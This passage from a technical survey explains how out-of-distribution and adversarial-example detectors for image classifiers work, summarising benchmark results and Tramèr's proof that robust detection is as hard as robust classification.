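Real activations often don't follow a normal distribution, and the score's quality varies a lot between networks as a result. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of the problem to the length of the activation vectors. In one strong network, long vectors consistently got high abnormality scores and short ones low scores, whether the image was normal or not. Their remedy is to divide every vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the score:

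$$\hat\phi(x) = \phi(x) / \lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2$$

In tests on 44 networks trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the average miss rate over five OOD datasets fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it rose for only three networks. Softmax and energy scores both had miss rates of about 53%.

Normalising the vectors also fixed the detector's failures on simple synthetic images. A set of 17 tests uses images that should be trivial to detect, such as plain black or single-colour ones. These images often cause weak activations and therefore short vectors. A detector fails a test if it misses at least 10% of the images. On three networks, the original Mahalanobis detector failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests, but with normalised vectors it failed none. Without normalisation, a black image, the usual reference input for integrated gradients, could pass as an ordinary photograph.

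### Distance to the nearest training examples

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the assumption of a normal distribution altogether. Their detector stores the normalised activation vector of every training example. For a new input it computes the distance to each stored vector, sorts the distances, and returns the *k*-th smallest:

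$$a(x) = \lVert \hat\phi(x) - \hat\phi(x_{(k)}) \rVert_2$$

Here $x_{(k)}$ is the *k*-th nearest training example. They used *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and *k* = 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. A larger *k* makes the score less sensitive to stray training examples. If an input's three nearest training examples are at distances 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, then *k* = 1 gives a score of 0.1 and the input looks familiar, though only one example is near it. With *k* = 3 the score is 0.9.

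Distance to the nearest training examples can reveal an unusual input that distance to the class mean misses, such as one that falls between two clusters of the same class. Suppose that, in one dimension, half of a class's examples lie near −3 and half near 3. The mean is 0, so an input at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though the nearest examples are about 3 away.

On a network trained on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 29% of OOD images on average and the original Mahalanobis detector missed 38%, but which one did better depended on the type of image. Mahalanobis missed fewer photographs of house numbers than nearest neighbours did (9% versus 28%) but more photographs of places (84% versus 48%).

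### Results on current benchmarks

OpenOOD, the most widely used benchmark, divides OOD datasets into near and far. Near-OOD images resemble the training classes in appearance or meaning, while far-OOD images are plainly different. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists the benchmark's datasets, which for a CIFAR-10 classifier include CIFAR-100 photographs as near-OOD and handwritten digits as far-OOD.

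*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports results for ImageNet classifiers on version 1.5 of the benchmark. The near sets, NINCO and SSB-hard, contain objects outside the 1,000 classes. The far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers, and ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. GEN, a 2023 successor to the softmax score, uses entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes. All figures are AUROCs.

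| Score | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | Swin-T, near | Swin-T, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GEN | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Energy | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
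| Mahalanobis++ | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Mahalanobis++ with PLUS | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The energy score does worse than plain softmax on both transformers, so the overall level of the logits evidently isn't a reliable signal for those networks. Among the older scores and their direct successors, Mahalanobis++ does best on far-OOD images, but GEN matches or beats it on near-OOD images for two of the three networks.

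A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 can still miss many OOD inputs. On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis++ missed 25% of far-OOD images and 66% of near-OOD images when its threshold was set to flag 5% of normal images.

PLUS, in the last row, is Shin and Kim's own addition. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. For each class, they select the 16 directions that are most active on its training images. They then calculate a new input's Mahalanobis distance within the 16 directions of its predicted class, using that class's own covariance matrix. This distance measures how atypical the input is of the class in its defining features. PLUS puts the distance on the same scale as an existing detector's score and adds it to that score at half weight. This improved near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors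 and seven networks, but on ViT-B/16 it lowered the near-OOD miss rate of Mahalanobis++ only from 66% to 64%.

Stronger networks do better on these benchmarks, but Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found a set of images that remains difficult for them. They took images from ImageNet's own validation set that a large relabelling effort had not assigned to any class, and kept the 655 that annotators could identify as something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. For the network EVA02-L, the best of 21 detectors on each dataset missed 1% of iNaturalist plants, 17% of NINCO and 65% of the new set. The lowest miss rate on the new set for any of the eight classifiers was 64%.

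Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks take their OOD images from other sources, so a detector may respond to where a photograph came from as well as what it shows. The OOD images in their benchmark came through the same collection process as the normal ones. That probably explains part of the gap, but these images are also unusually difficult, because they fooled the people who first labelled ImageNet. The 65% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a detector would miss an ordinary unfamiliar object.

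Benchmarks can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes near-OOD tests in which researchers label one of the trained classes "OOD" but still fit the detector to data that includes it. A poor score on such a test is little evidence that the detector is bad. Good results on photographs don't necessarily carry over to other data. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, reran Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors on test sets that other researchers had designed around physical differences. The average AUROC was within about 0.05 of chance.

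### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors tend to find a small foreign object more easily when it looks similar to the part of the image that the classifier relies on. This is an exception to the pattern suggested by the division into near and far, that inputs are easier to detect the less they resemble the training data. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

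In the main experiment, Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using only photographs free of ink marks, rulers and colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors on photographs that did contain ink or charts, grouped by whether the ink or chart was close in colour to a lesion. Red ink counted as similar, and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar. The whole study covered seven benchmarks and three network architectures, and the researchers labelled 11,355 images by colour.

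The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Across the skin benchmarks with real objects, detectors that use hidden activations had an AUROC on average 7.1 percentage points lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones. Although the AUROC of detectors that use the classifier's output or last hidden layer fell by only 1.5 points, the best of them reached 0.77 on colour charts of dissimilar colours, compared with 0.96 for the best activation-based detector. On dissimilar ink, the best of each group reached about 0.75.

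Red ink might differ from black ink in other ways, such as where doctors draw it, so the researchers also recoloured the charts digitally. Most detectors still did worse on the dissimilar colours. In another experiment, the researchers changed the classifier instead of the object. The heart appears bright in chest X-rays, and a Mahalanobis detector on a heart-disease classifier found bright squares more easily than dark ones. After the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, dark squares were easier to find. The differences were modest, about 6% and 4%, but the reversal is good evidence that the features the classifier learned cause the effect.

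Their explanation is that the inverse covariance matrix gives less weight to deviations in high-variance directions. In the two-class example above, a deviation of 2 adds 16 to the score in the low-variance direction but only 4 in the high-variance direction. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in ink colour appeared mainly in high-variance directions of the activations, so they add little to the score, although the correlation was moderate (0.47). Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors. Varying the colours of the training images had inconsistent effects, and strong variation reduced classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

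Detection was also worse for dissimilar ink colours in photographs of pills and metal nuts. For the nuts, the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.37, meaning it tended to rate nuts with dissimilar ink as more normal than clean ones. But these two test sets contained only 18 and 16 abnormal images, so the exact figures are unreliable.

The marks that detectors missed reduced the skin classifier's accuracy, by about 20 percentage points for purple ink and 9 for black ink. Large objects are less of a concern, since detectors reliably found colour charts that covered more than a tenth of the image, whatever their colour. The results are somewhat optimistic because the study reports each detector with its best settings, which a hospital can't choose without knowing which marks to expect.

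### Do these scores measure the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better formulas won't solve these problems. Users of a detector want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Softmax and energy scores measure how sure the classifier is about which known class to choose, while Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure whether the activations are unusual. An input can be OOD even when the classifier is sure of its class and the activations look normal.

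In the two-class example, the second activation doesn't help tell the classes apart, so training a network only for that task won't necessarily teach it to compute that activation. If the network leaves it out, the input at (1, 2) becomes an input at 1, with a squared distance of 1 to the nearest class mean, and the detector accepts it. Li and colleagues produced the same failure with real images. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537.

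*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives a theoretical version of this argument for networks trained on a single kind of image. The fact that an image is an X-ray doesn't help a network tell one disease from another, although it would help to detect photographs of other things. The paper proves that the activations contain no information about the kind of image under idealised training, which keeps only the information needed to predict the labels. Real training discards less, so some of this information may remain.

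To measure how much information real networks keep for telling normal images from OOD ones, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the networks' activations for both. Real detectors can't train on the OOD images they will face, so they treat the classifier's errors as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of new classes, the error stayed above 5% even for a very large network trained on internet-scale data. A non-linear classifier might have done better on the same activations, so some of this error may be reducible.

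Actual detectors did much worse than this linear classifier, so they fail to use available information. The Mahalanobis score adds up deviations in all directions, most of which are irrelevant to any particular kind of abnormal input. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to select the relevant directions, the score's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer can't select them in advance without knowing which kind of abnormal input will appear.

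Confidence-based scores also wrongly flag normal inputs that are merely ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images was only about 0.6.

One response is to show the network some abnormal inputs during training. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that if a developer trains the network to give low energy to normal data and high energy to a set of outliers, the ideal result is equivalent to a classifier that separates the two. The energy score then does indicate whether an input is unlike the training data, at least for those outliers. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, training with a huge collection of web images as outliers cut the average miss rate from 33% to 3%.

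Li and colleagues argue that training with outliers helps only if they resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network meets later. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice. In another experiment, training with outliers reduced accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions by more than 10%.

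Another option is to model the normal data and flag improbable inputs. Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that a perfect model can be a worse detector than a wrong one. Let normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution around 0 and abnormal ones around 2, both with variance 1. Flagging inputs that are improbable under the true distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model with its centre moved far to the left gives 0.92, because it assigns lower probability to inputs further to the right. A developer might still prefer the accurate model, because if the abnormal inputs lie around −2 instead, its AUROC is still 0.86, while that of the wrong model drops to 0.08.

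The ideal score is the ratio between the input's probabilities under the abnormal and normal distributions. Zhang and Wischik defend this ratio as the principled method in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. But it requires some description of the abnormal inputs, and *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that theory offers no general guarantee that a rule fitted to one kind of OOD data will work on another.

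Results from 2026 support part of the objection and weaken another part. PLUS slightly improved near-OOD detection using normal data alone, so existing scores had not extracted everything they could. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested models that match images with text, so they can compare an image with the names of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The average miss rate over eight such models was 75% with names from a general dictionary, 59% with a language model's suggestions for close relatives of each class, and 14% with the correct names of the OOD objects. The best model missed 6% with the correct names. These models had evidently learned to distinguish the objects, but the detector lacked the right names to compare them with. The models were also trained on far more than ImageNet's classes, so these results don't refute the claim that a narrowly trained classifier can lack the information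 altogether.

Changes in recording conditions, such as a new scanner, can be hard to detect from a classifier's outputs and activations because developers design and train the classifier to ignore them. The better they succeed, the less the outputs and activations differ between scanners. Li and colleagues therefore consider scores based on these a poor way to detect covariate shift. The change can still matter for explaining a prediction, since the classifier may handle the attribution method's altered copies of an image less well than the original. A hospital can usually identify a new device or site from the image's metadata, but it needs a detector that examines the image itself to find ink on a patient's skin.

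## How can a detector tell that an input was altered to mislead the model?

Detectors designed to find unfamiliar inputs often miss adversarial examples, because these differ so little from normal inputs. Some detectors built specifically for adversarial examples compare the model's prediction on the input with its prediction on a changed copy. Others compare the input with normal data, or search the image for statistical traces of the attacker's changes. Many catch most attacks that aren't designed to evade them, but it is much harder to show that a detector also works against an attacker who knows about it.

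### Why OOD detectors miss adversarial examples

A tiny change to the pixels can cause a large change in the activations, because every layer can amplify it. In the earlier Mahalanobis example, the class means are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the variances are 1 and 0.25. If an attack moves an input's activations from the first mean to the second, their distance to the nearest mean is zero, which is the most normal score possible. A classifier based on both distributions would give the wrong class a probability of 0.9997, so softmax confidence wouldn't reveal the attack either. The nearest-neighbour detector would also score the input as normal, because training examples would surround its activations.

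Real attacks don't all make an altered input resemble ordinary data inside the model, and how well a detector works depends heavily on the attack. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, added adversarial examples to the OpenOOD benchmark and tested 16 post-hoc detectors on the result, AdvOpenOOD. It uses four attacks. FGSM changes the image in a single step, PGD takes many small steps, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth attack applies PGD to one patch of the image and may change it visibly. On ImageNet, FGSM and PGD could change each pixel value by at most 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the patch measured 60 by 60 pixels. All four attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector.

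Each attack fooled the ResNet-50 classifier on at least 93% of the images. The table gives the AUROC of six detectors for telling attacked images from clean ones. Relative Mahalanobis is a variant of the Mahalanobis detector that subtracts the input's distance to the training data as a whole.

| Score | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
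| GEN | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Energy | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Softmax, GEN and energy almost always rated the PGD images as more normal than the clean ones. With the threshold set so that 95% of clean images passed, the softmax and energy detectors also passed every PGD image. This is probably because PGD keeps stepping after the label has changed, which drives the wrong class's logit above the level that ordinary photographs produce. DeepFool stops close to the boundary between two classes, where the classifier's confidence is lower. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns more generally that confidence and energy scores may miss adversarial inputs with confident wrong predictions.

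A reversed energy score would catch nearly all the PGD images, but its AUROC on DeepFool images would drop to 0.36. It would also fail on the unfamiliar objects that the energy score was designed to find.

The Mahalanobis detector had the lowest AUROC of the older scores on ordinary OOD images, yet on the same type of network it separates PGD images from clean ones almost perfectly (0.9995). It is at chance on DeepFool. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that detectors do well on either attacks or natural shifts, but rarely on both. Results also change with the network and dataset. On a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector reached 0.84 on PGD and 0.80 on DeepFool, while softmax reached 0.44 and 0.87. A developer therefore can't predict how well a detector will catch a given attack from its results on an OOD benchmark or on a different attack.

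### Comparing predictions on changed copies

One way to find an adversarial example is to simplify the image and check whether the prediction survives. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after slight smoothing, but a computed change may depend on exact pixel values that the smoothing destroys. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, turned this into a score. If $P(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for the original and $P(x_{sq})$ the list for the simplified copy, then

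$$a(x) = \sum_c \lvert P_c(x) - P_c(x_{sq}) \rvert$$

The score runs from 0, when the two predictions are identical, to 2, when each prediction gives a probability of 1 to a different class. Suppose an image gets probabilities of 0.05 for cat, 0.90 for truck and 0.05 for bird, and the simplified copy gets 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The score is 0.80 + 0.80 + 0 = 1.6. The threshold in the CIFAR-10 experiment was 1.14, so the detector would flag this image.

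Xu and colleagues simplified each image in several ways and took the highest score. The first method reduces the number of values a pixel can take. On handwritten digits, where pixels run from 0 to 1, they rounded every pixel to black or white, so a pixel that an attacker raises from 0.1 to 0.4 still rounds to 0. Rounding does little against attacks that change a few pixels drastically, but median smoothing removes these isolated changes by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. On one such attack on digits, rounding caught about 56% of the successful examples and median smoothing caught at least 89%. A third method averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

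They chose the threshold using only normal images, so that at most 5% of them exceeded it. The combined detector found 98% of successful adversarial examples on the digits (with a 4% false positive rate), 85% on CIFAR-10 (5%) and 86% on ImageNet (8%).

These averages cover up to eleven attacks, and detection rates varied widely among them. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught all the examples from one of the most refined attacks of the time, but only 21% of those from FGSM, the simplest. Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM's larger changes survived the simplification. Stronger simplification might remove them, but it also damages normal images. Median smoothing alone lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95% to 89%, and every normal image whose prediction changes is a potential false alarm. The method thus assumes that some level of simplification removes the attack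 but preserves the content, which becomes less plausible as the attack's changes get larger.

Noise can replace the simplification. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) added random noise to an input and measured how the differences between logits moved. Let *y* be the predicted class, *z* any other class and η the noise. The core of the score is

$$a(x) = \max_{z \neq y} \; \mathbb{E}_\eta \Big[ \big(S_z(x+\eta) - S_y(x+\eta)\big) - \big(S_z(x) - S_y(x)\big) \Big]$$

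The score is the largest average gain that noise gives any other class relative to the predicted one. Suppose an attacked image of a cat has logits of 4 for cat and 6 for truck, and with noise they average 5 and 4.5. Cat's logit minus truck's rises from −2 to 0.5, so the score is 2.5. For a real truck, the logits might go from 1 and 6 to 1.2 and 5.8, which gives a score of 0.4. The class that gains most also suggests what the image showed before the attack.

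Roth and colleagues assume that a classifier has learned to keep its predictions stable when a little noise is added to a normal input. They also assume that an adversarial change is so finely tuned that noise partly undoes it. The second assumption fails if the change pushes the input far into the wrong class. Noise then moves the logits no more than it would for a normal member of that class, so the detection score stays low.

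Squeezing and noise probing both measure changes in the prediction, so they can miss manipulations like those of Ghorbani and colleagues, which change the attribution map but leave the prediction almost unchanged.

### Comparing the input with normal data

Instead of probing the classifier, a developer can train a second network on normal inputs and see how well a new input fits. Meng and Chen (2017) did this in *MagNet*. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on normal images only. The score is the reconstruction error, the distance between the image and its rebuilt version:

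$$a(x) = \lVert x - \mathrm{ae}(x) \rVert$$

Detection with an autoencoder is based on the hypothesis that normal images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel combinations, and that adversarial examples lie off it. An autoencoder that has learned this surface should rebuild normal images accurately and pull other images back towards it, leaving a larger difference between the input and the rebuilt image.

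An autoencoder's ordinary error can hide a small attack. If an image has 10,000 pixels and the autoencoder is typically off by 0.05 per pixel, the error has a length of 0.05 × √10,000 = 5. An attack that changes every pixel by 0.02, like the earlier one on the linear model, has a length of 2. If the autoencoder removes the attack completely, and the attack is unrelated to the ordinary error, the total error has a length of √(25 + 4), or about 5.4. This 8% increase is probably smaller than the variation in error between normal photographs.

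Meng and Chen therefore added a second score, which compares the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction. If *P* and *Q* are the two lists of probabilities and *M* is their average, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c \log\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c \log\frac{Q_c}{M_c}$$

This method is close to feature squeezing, but it uses a trained network instead of smoothing. Softmax probabilities bunch up near 1, which makes a drop in probability hard to see. With two classes, logit differences of 15 and 5 both give a top probability above 0.99. Dividing the logits by 10 first changes these probabilities to 0.82 and 0.62.

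MagNet also passes the rebuilt image to the classifier, so an attack fails if a detector flags it or if reconstruction restores the right label. By this measure, MagNet stopped at least 99% of the examples from nine of ten attacks on handwritten digits, and 92% from the tenth. On CIFAR-10 it stopped 76% to 100%, depending on the attack, and accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. Xu and colleagues compared MagNet with feature squeezing at equal false positive rates. MagNet detected more of the successful attacks on digits (96% versus 79%) but fewer on CIFAR-10 (50% versus 62%). CIFAR-10's photographs vary more than digits, so it is harder for an autoencoder to learn what normal images look like.

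All these results assume an attacker who doesn't know MagNet's parameters. Meng and Chen reported that performance dropped sharply when the attacker knew them. When they tested the reconstruction step alone on CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell to about 0%. Choosing one of eight autoencoders at random raised it to about 81%. We would expect that figure if the attack defeats the autoencoder it was prepared for and about 7% of the attacks also defeat each of the other seven. The result is weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who prepares for all eight.

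*BAARD* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2023) compares the input directly with the training data. The idea comes from chemistry, where researchers don't trust a model's prediction for a compound too different from those it was trained on. BAARD has three tests, and for images it applies them to activations instead of pixels.

The first test looks at each feature separately. It takes the training examples of the predicted class ŷ, computes the mean and standard deviation of every feature, and returns the largest deviation:

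$$s_1(x) = \max_i \frac{\lvert x_i - \mu_{\hat y, i} \rvert}{\sigma_{\hat y, i}}$$

The second test measures the average angular distance between the input and its five nearest training examples of the predicted class. If the classifier reads an altered 4 as a 3, the nearest 3s should be further away than they would be for a real 3.

The third test finds the 100 training examples nearest to the input, whatever their class, and compares the classifier's predictions for them with its prediction for the input. Suppose the altered 4's neighbors are still mostly 4s, and the classifier gives them an average probability of 0.02 of being a 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If it gives the altered image a probability of 0.95, the score is (0.95 − 0.02)/0.05, or 18.6. A simple classifier then combines the three scores. Chang and colleagues fitted it to both normal and adversarial examples, so BAARD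 needs some attacks for training.

BAARD assumes that an attacked input stays close to examples of its true class while its prediction changes. This assumption fails if the activations move to the new class along with the prediction, as in the Mahalanobis example. Chang and colleagues saw signs of this on CIFAR-10, where the third test fell below chance under stronger attacks because the classifier became more confident in its mistakes. The first test improved under those attacks because the features became extreme.

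Their comparison with older detectors shows how much detection depends on the size of the change. The table gives the share of attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier that each detector caught at a 5% false positive rate. APGD is an improved form of PGD. A "small" change is just large enough to fool the classifier almost every time, and a "large" one is at least twice that size and leaves visible traces.

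| Detector | Small, limit per pixel | Large, limit per pixel | Small, limit on total change | Large, limit on total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 75.7% | 24.7% | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Noise probing | 95.2% | 0.2% | 95.5% | 2.6% |
| BAARD | 35.4% | 100% | 16.4% | 96.1% |

Noise probing is the best of the three detectors on small per-pixel changes and almost useless on large ones, while BAARD does the reverse. AUROC doesn't fully show this drop, because noise probing still scored 0.67 on the large changes while catching only one attack in 500 at the chosen threshold. An operator could run both kinds of detector and accept more false alarms, but the table doesn't show how well they would detect changes of intermediate size.

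BAARD also works on tabular data and on models that are not neural networks. With a support vector machine that classifies banknotes, it caught 87% of small changes and all large ones. On breast cancer data, it caught 22% of small changes and 8% of large ones, and no detector in the comparison was reliable on that data.

### Looking for traces in the image itself

More recent detectors often don't use the classifier under attack at all. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) reduces each image to 51 numbers and uses them to train small classifiers to tell attacked images from clean ones. Nine of the numbers describe how the image's energy is divided between coarse structure and fine detail, and 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes. Two cover edges and texture, and one measures how far the image's features lie from those of a normal reference set. The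 assumption is that attacks leave noise-like fine detail that real photographs lack.

FeatureLens had an accuracy between 97.8% and 99.85% when the training and test images came from the same attack, on test sets that were half attacked and half clean. Attacks absent from the training data are a more useful test. When trained on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes very small changes, FeatureLens still classified over 98% of FGSM and PGD images correctly. Its lowest accuracy was 86.2%, using a small neural network trained on Carlini–Wagner and tested on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. That is about the same as the 86.3% scored by an older detector that clusters a network's activation patterns. FeatureLens reached 89.8% on DAmageNet when it used a set of decision trees instead of the neural network.

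The AUROC in that lowest case was still 0.992, so the scores ranked the images almost perfectly. However, the threshold learned from one attack was wrong for the other. An operator could correct the threshold with a few examples of the new attack, but wouldn't have them if the attack were unknown. Setting the threshold on normal images alone, as Xu and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that clean and attacked images are linearly separable in the 51 features. The proof constructs a plane that separates one clean image from its own attacked version. Such a plane exists between any two different points, so the proof doesn't show that a single plane can separate all clean images from all attacked ones. The evidence for the detector comes from the experiments, which didn't include an attacker who knew about the detector.

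*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) describes a detector that needs no training and computes a single number that grows with fine, irregular variation between neighbouring pixels. On a standard test photograph of peppers, FGSM raised the number at least fourfold and PGD roughly doubled it, while a smooth change of the same strength moved it by less than 1%. One photograph can't establish a detection rate, but the contrast shows that the detector measures a by-product of common attacks, which a change doesn't need to have to mislead a classifier.

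Models that match images with text can also provide evidence independent of the classifier. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) compares an image's representation in such a model with those of a fixed set of phrases and combines the similarities into one score, without needing examples of attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly records how a model's responses vary with the prompt.

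### What a detector can promise against an informed attacker

Many published detectors failed once attackers adapted to them, so a high detection rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a detector will catch an attacker who knows how it works. Researchers increasingly test against such attackers. For example, *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, includes attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector in its final evaluation.

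Testing a detector against attacks can only show that those particular attacks failed. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands all attacks up to a certain size can be turned into a classifier that withstands all attacks up to half that size. The result offers another check on a detector. Such classifiers are very hard to build, so a detector's claimed robustness is suspect if it implies a classifier far more robust than any built so far.

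The theorem treats the classifier and detector as one system, which either returns a class or rejects the input. The system is *robust* at distance ε on a normal input *x* if it classifies *x* correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every input within ε of *x*. The first condition excludes a system that rejects everything.

From this system, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects. For a new input $\hat x$, it works as follows:

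1. Run the system on $\hat x$. If it returns a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all inputs within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for one that the system accepts, and return the class of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random class.

Suppose that an attacker has moved *x* by at most ε/2 to get $\hat x$. The search in the second step can't come up empty, because *x* itself lies within ε/2 of $\hat x$ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other input $x'$ first. But the distance from *x* to $x'$ can't exceed the distance from *x* to $\hat x$ plus the distance from $\hat x$ to $x'$:

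$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The system is robust at distance ε, so it correctly classifies every input it accepts within that distance, including $x'$. The new classifier is therefore correct on $\hat x$.

A one-dimensional example shows why the distance has to be halved. Suppose the normal input is at 0, its correct class is A, and ε is 1. The system returns A up to 0.2, rejects inputs between 0.2 and 1, and returns B beyond 1. If an attacker moves the input to 0.5, the classifier searches from 0 to 1, where every input that isn't rejected is labeled A, so it returns A. If the attacker moves the input to 0.6, the classifier searches from 0.1 to 1.1 and may find an input labeled B.

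The same thing happens in error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but correct only one.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects every input that has a differently classified input within ε/2. If it accepted an attacked input under the wrong class, every point within ε/2 of that input would also have the wrong class, including the point halfway back to the original. But the classifier is robust at ε/2, so it must classify that halfway point correctly. Robust detection and robust classification are therefore equally hard, apart from the factor of two in ε and the computing time.

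To apply the theorem, Tramèr collected 14 published detectors and converted their results into a common measure, the share of inputs on which the system is robust. This share is at least

$$1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{miss rate} - \text{classification error}$$

One detector for CIFAR-10 had a false positive rate of at most 20% and missed at most 19% of attacks within a Euclidean distance of 4. The classifier it protected had an error rate of 5%. Together, these figures imply that the combined system is robust on at least 56% of inputs at distance 4, and hence that a classifier exists that is robust on at least 56% of inputs at distance 2. The best classifier known in 2021 was robust on 10% of inputs at distance 2.

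For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. Among the detectors described above, the comparison looks like this:

| Detector | Dataset | Largest change (ε) | Implied accuracy under attack at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | Euclidean distance 1 | at least 67% | 54% |
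| Noise probing | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |

Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these papers tested a few fixed attacks, and their results look like robustness only if one assumes those attacks are the worst possible. The first two rows therefore give reason to doubt that the detectors would stop every attack of that size. Noise probing passes the check, but its claim could still be false, because passing only means that the claim isn't surprising.

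The theorem doesn't prove that the surprising claims are wrong. A detector might contain a breakthrough in classification, but then its inventors should say so and expect close scrutiny. The argument also has a gap, because the classifier that Tramèr constructs could be impractically slow. For a neural network, the search in the second step is an optimisation problem with no known efficient solution. If slow robust classifiers are much easier to build than fast ones, a good detector would be less remarkable. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of data rather than computing time. Training against attacks already gives perfect accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, but it is difficult to get the same result on new images. His construction needs no additional training data.

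Detectors with mathematical guarantees fit the theory well. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, which implies that a detector can achieve the same guaranteed accuracy for changes of up to 8/255. A separately developed detector reached 37%.

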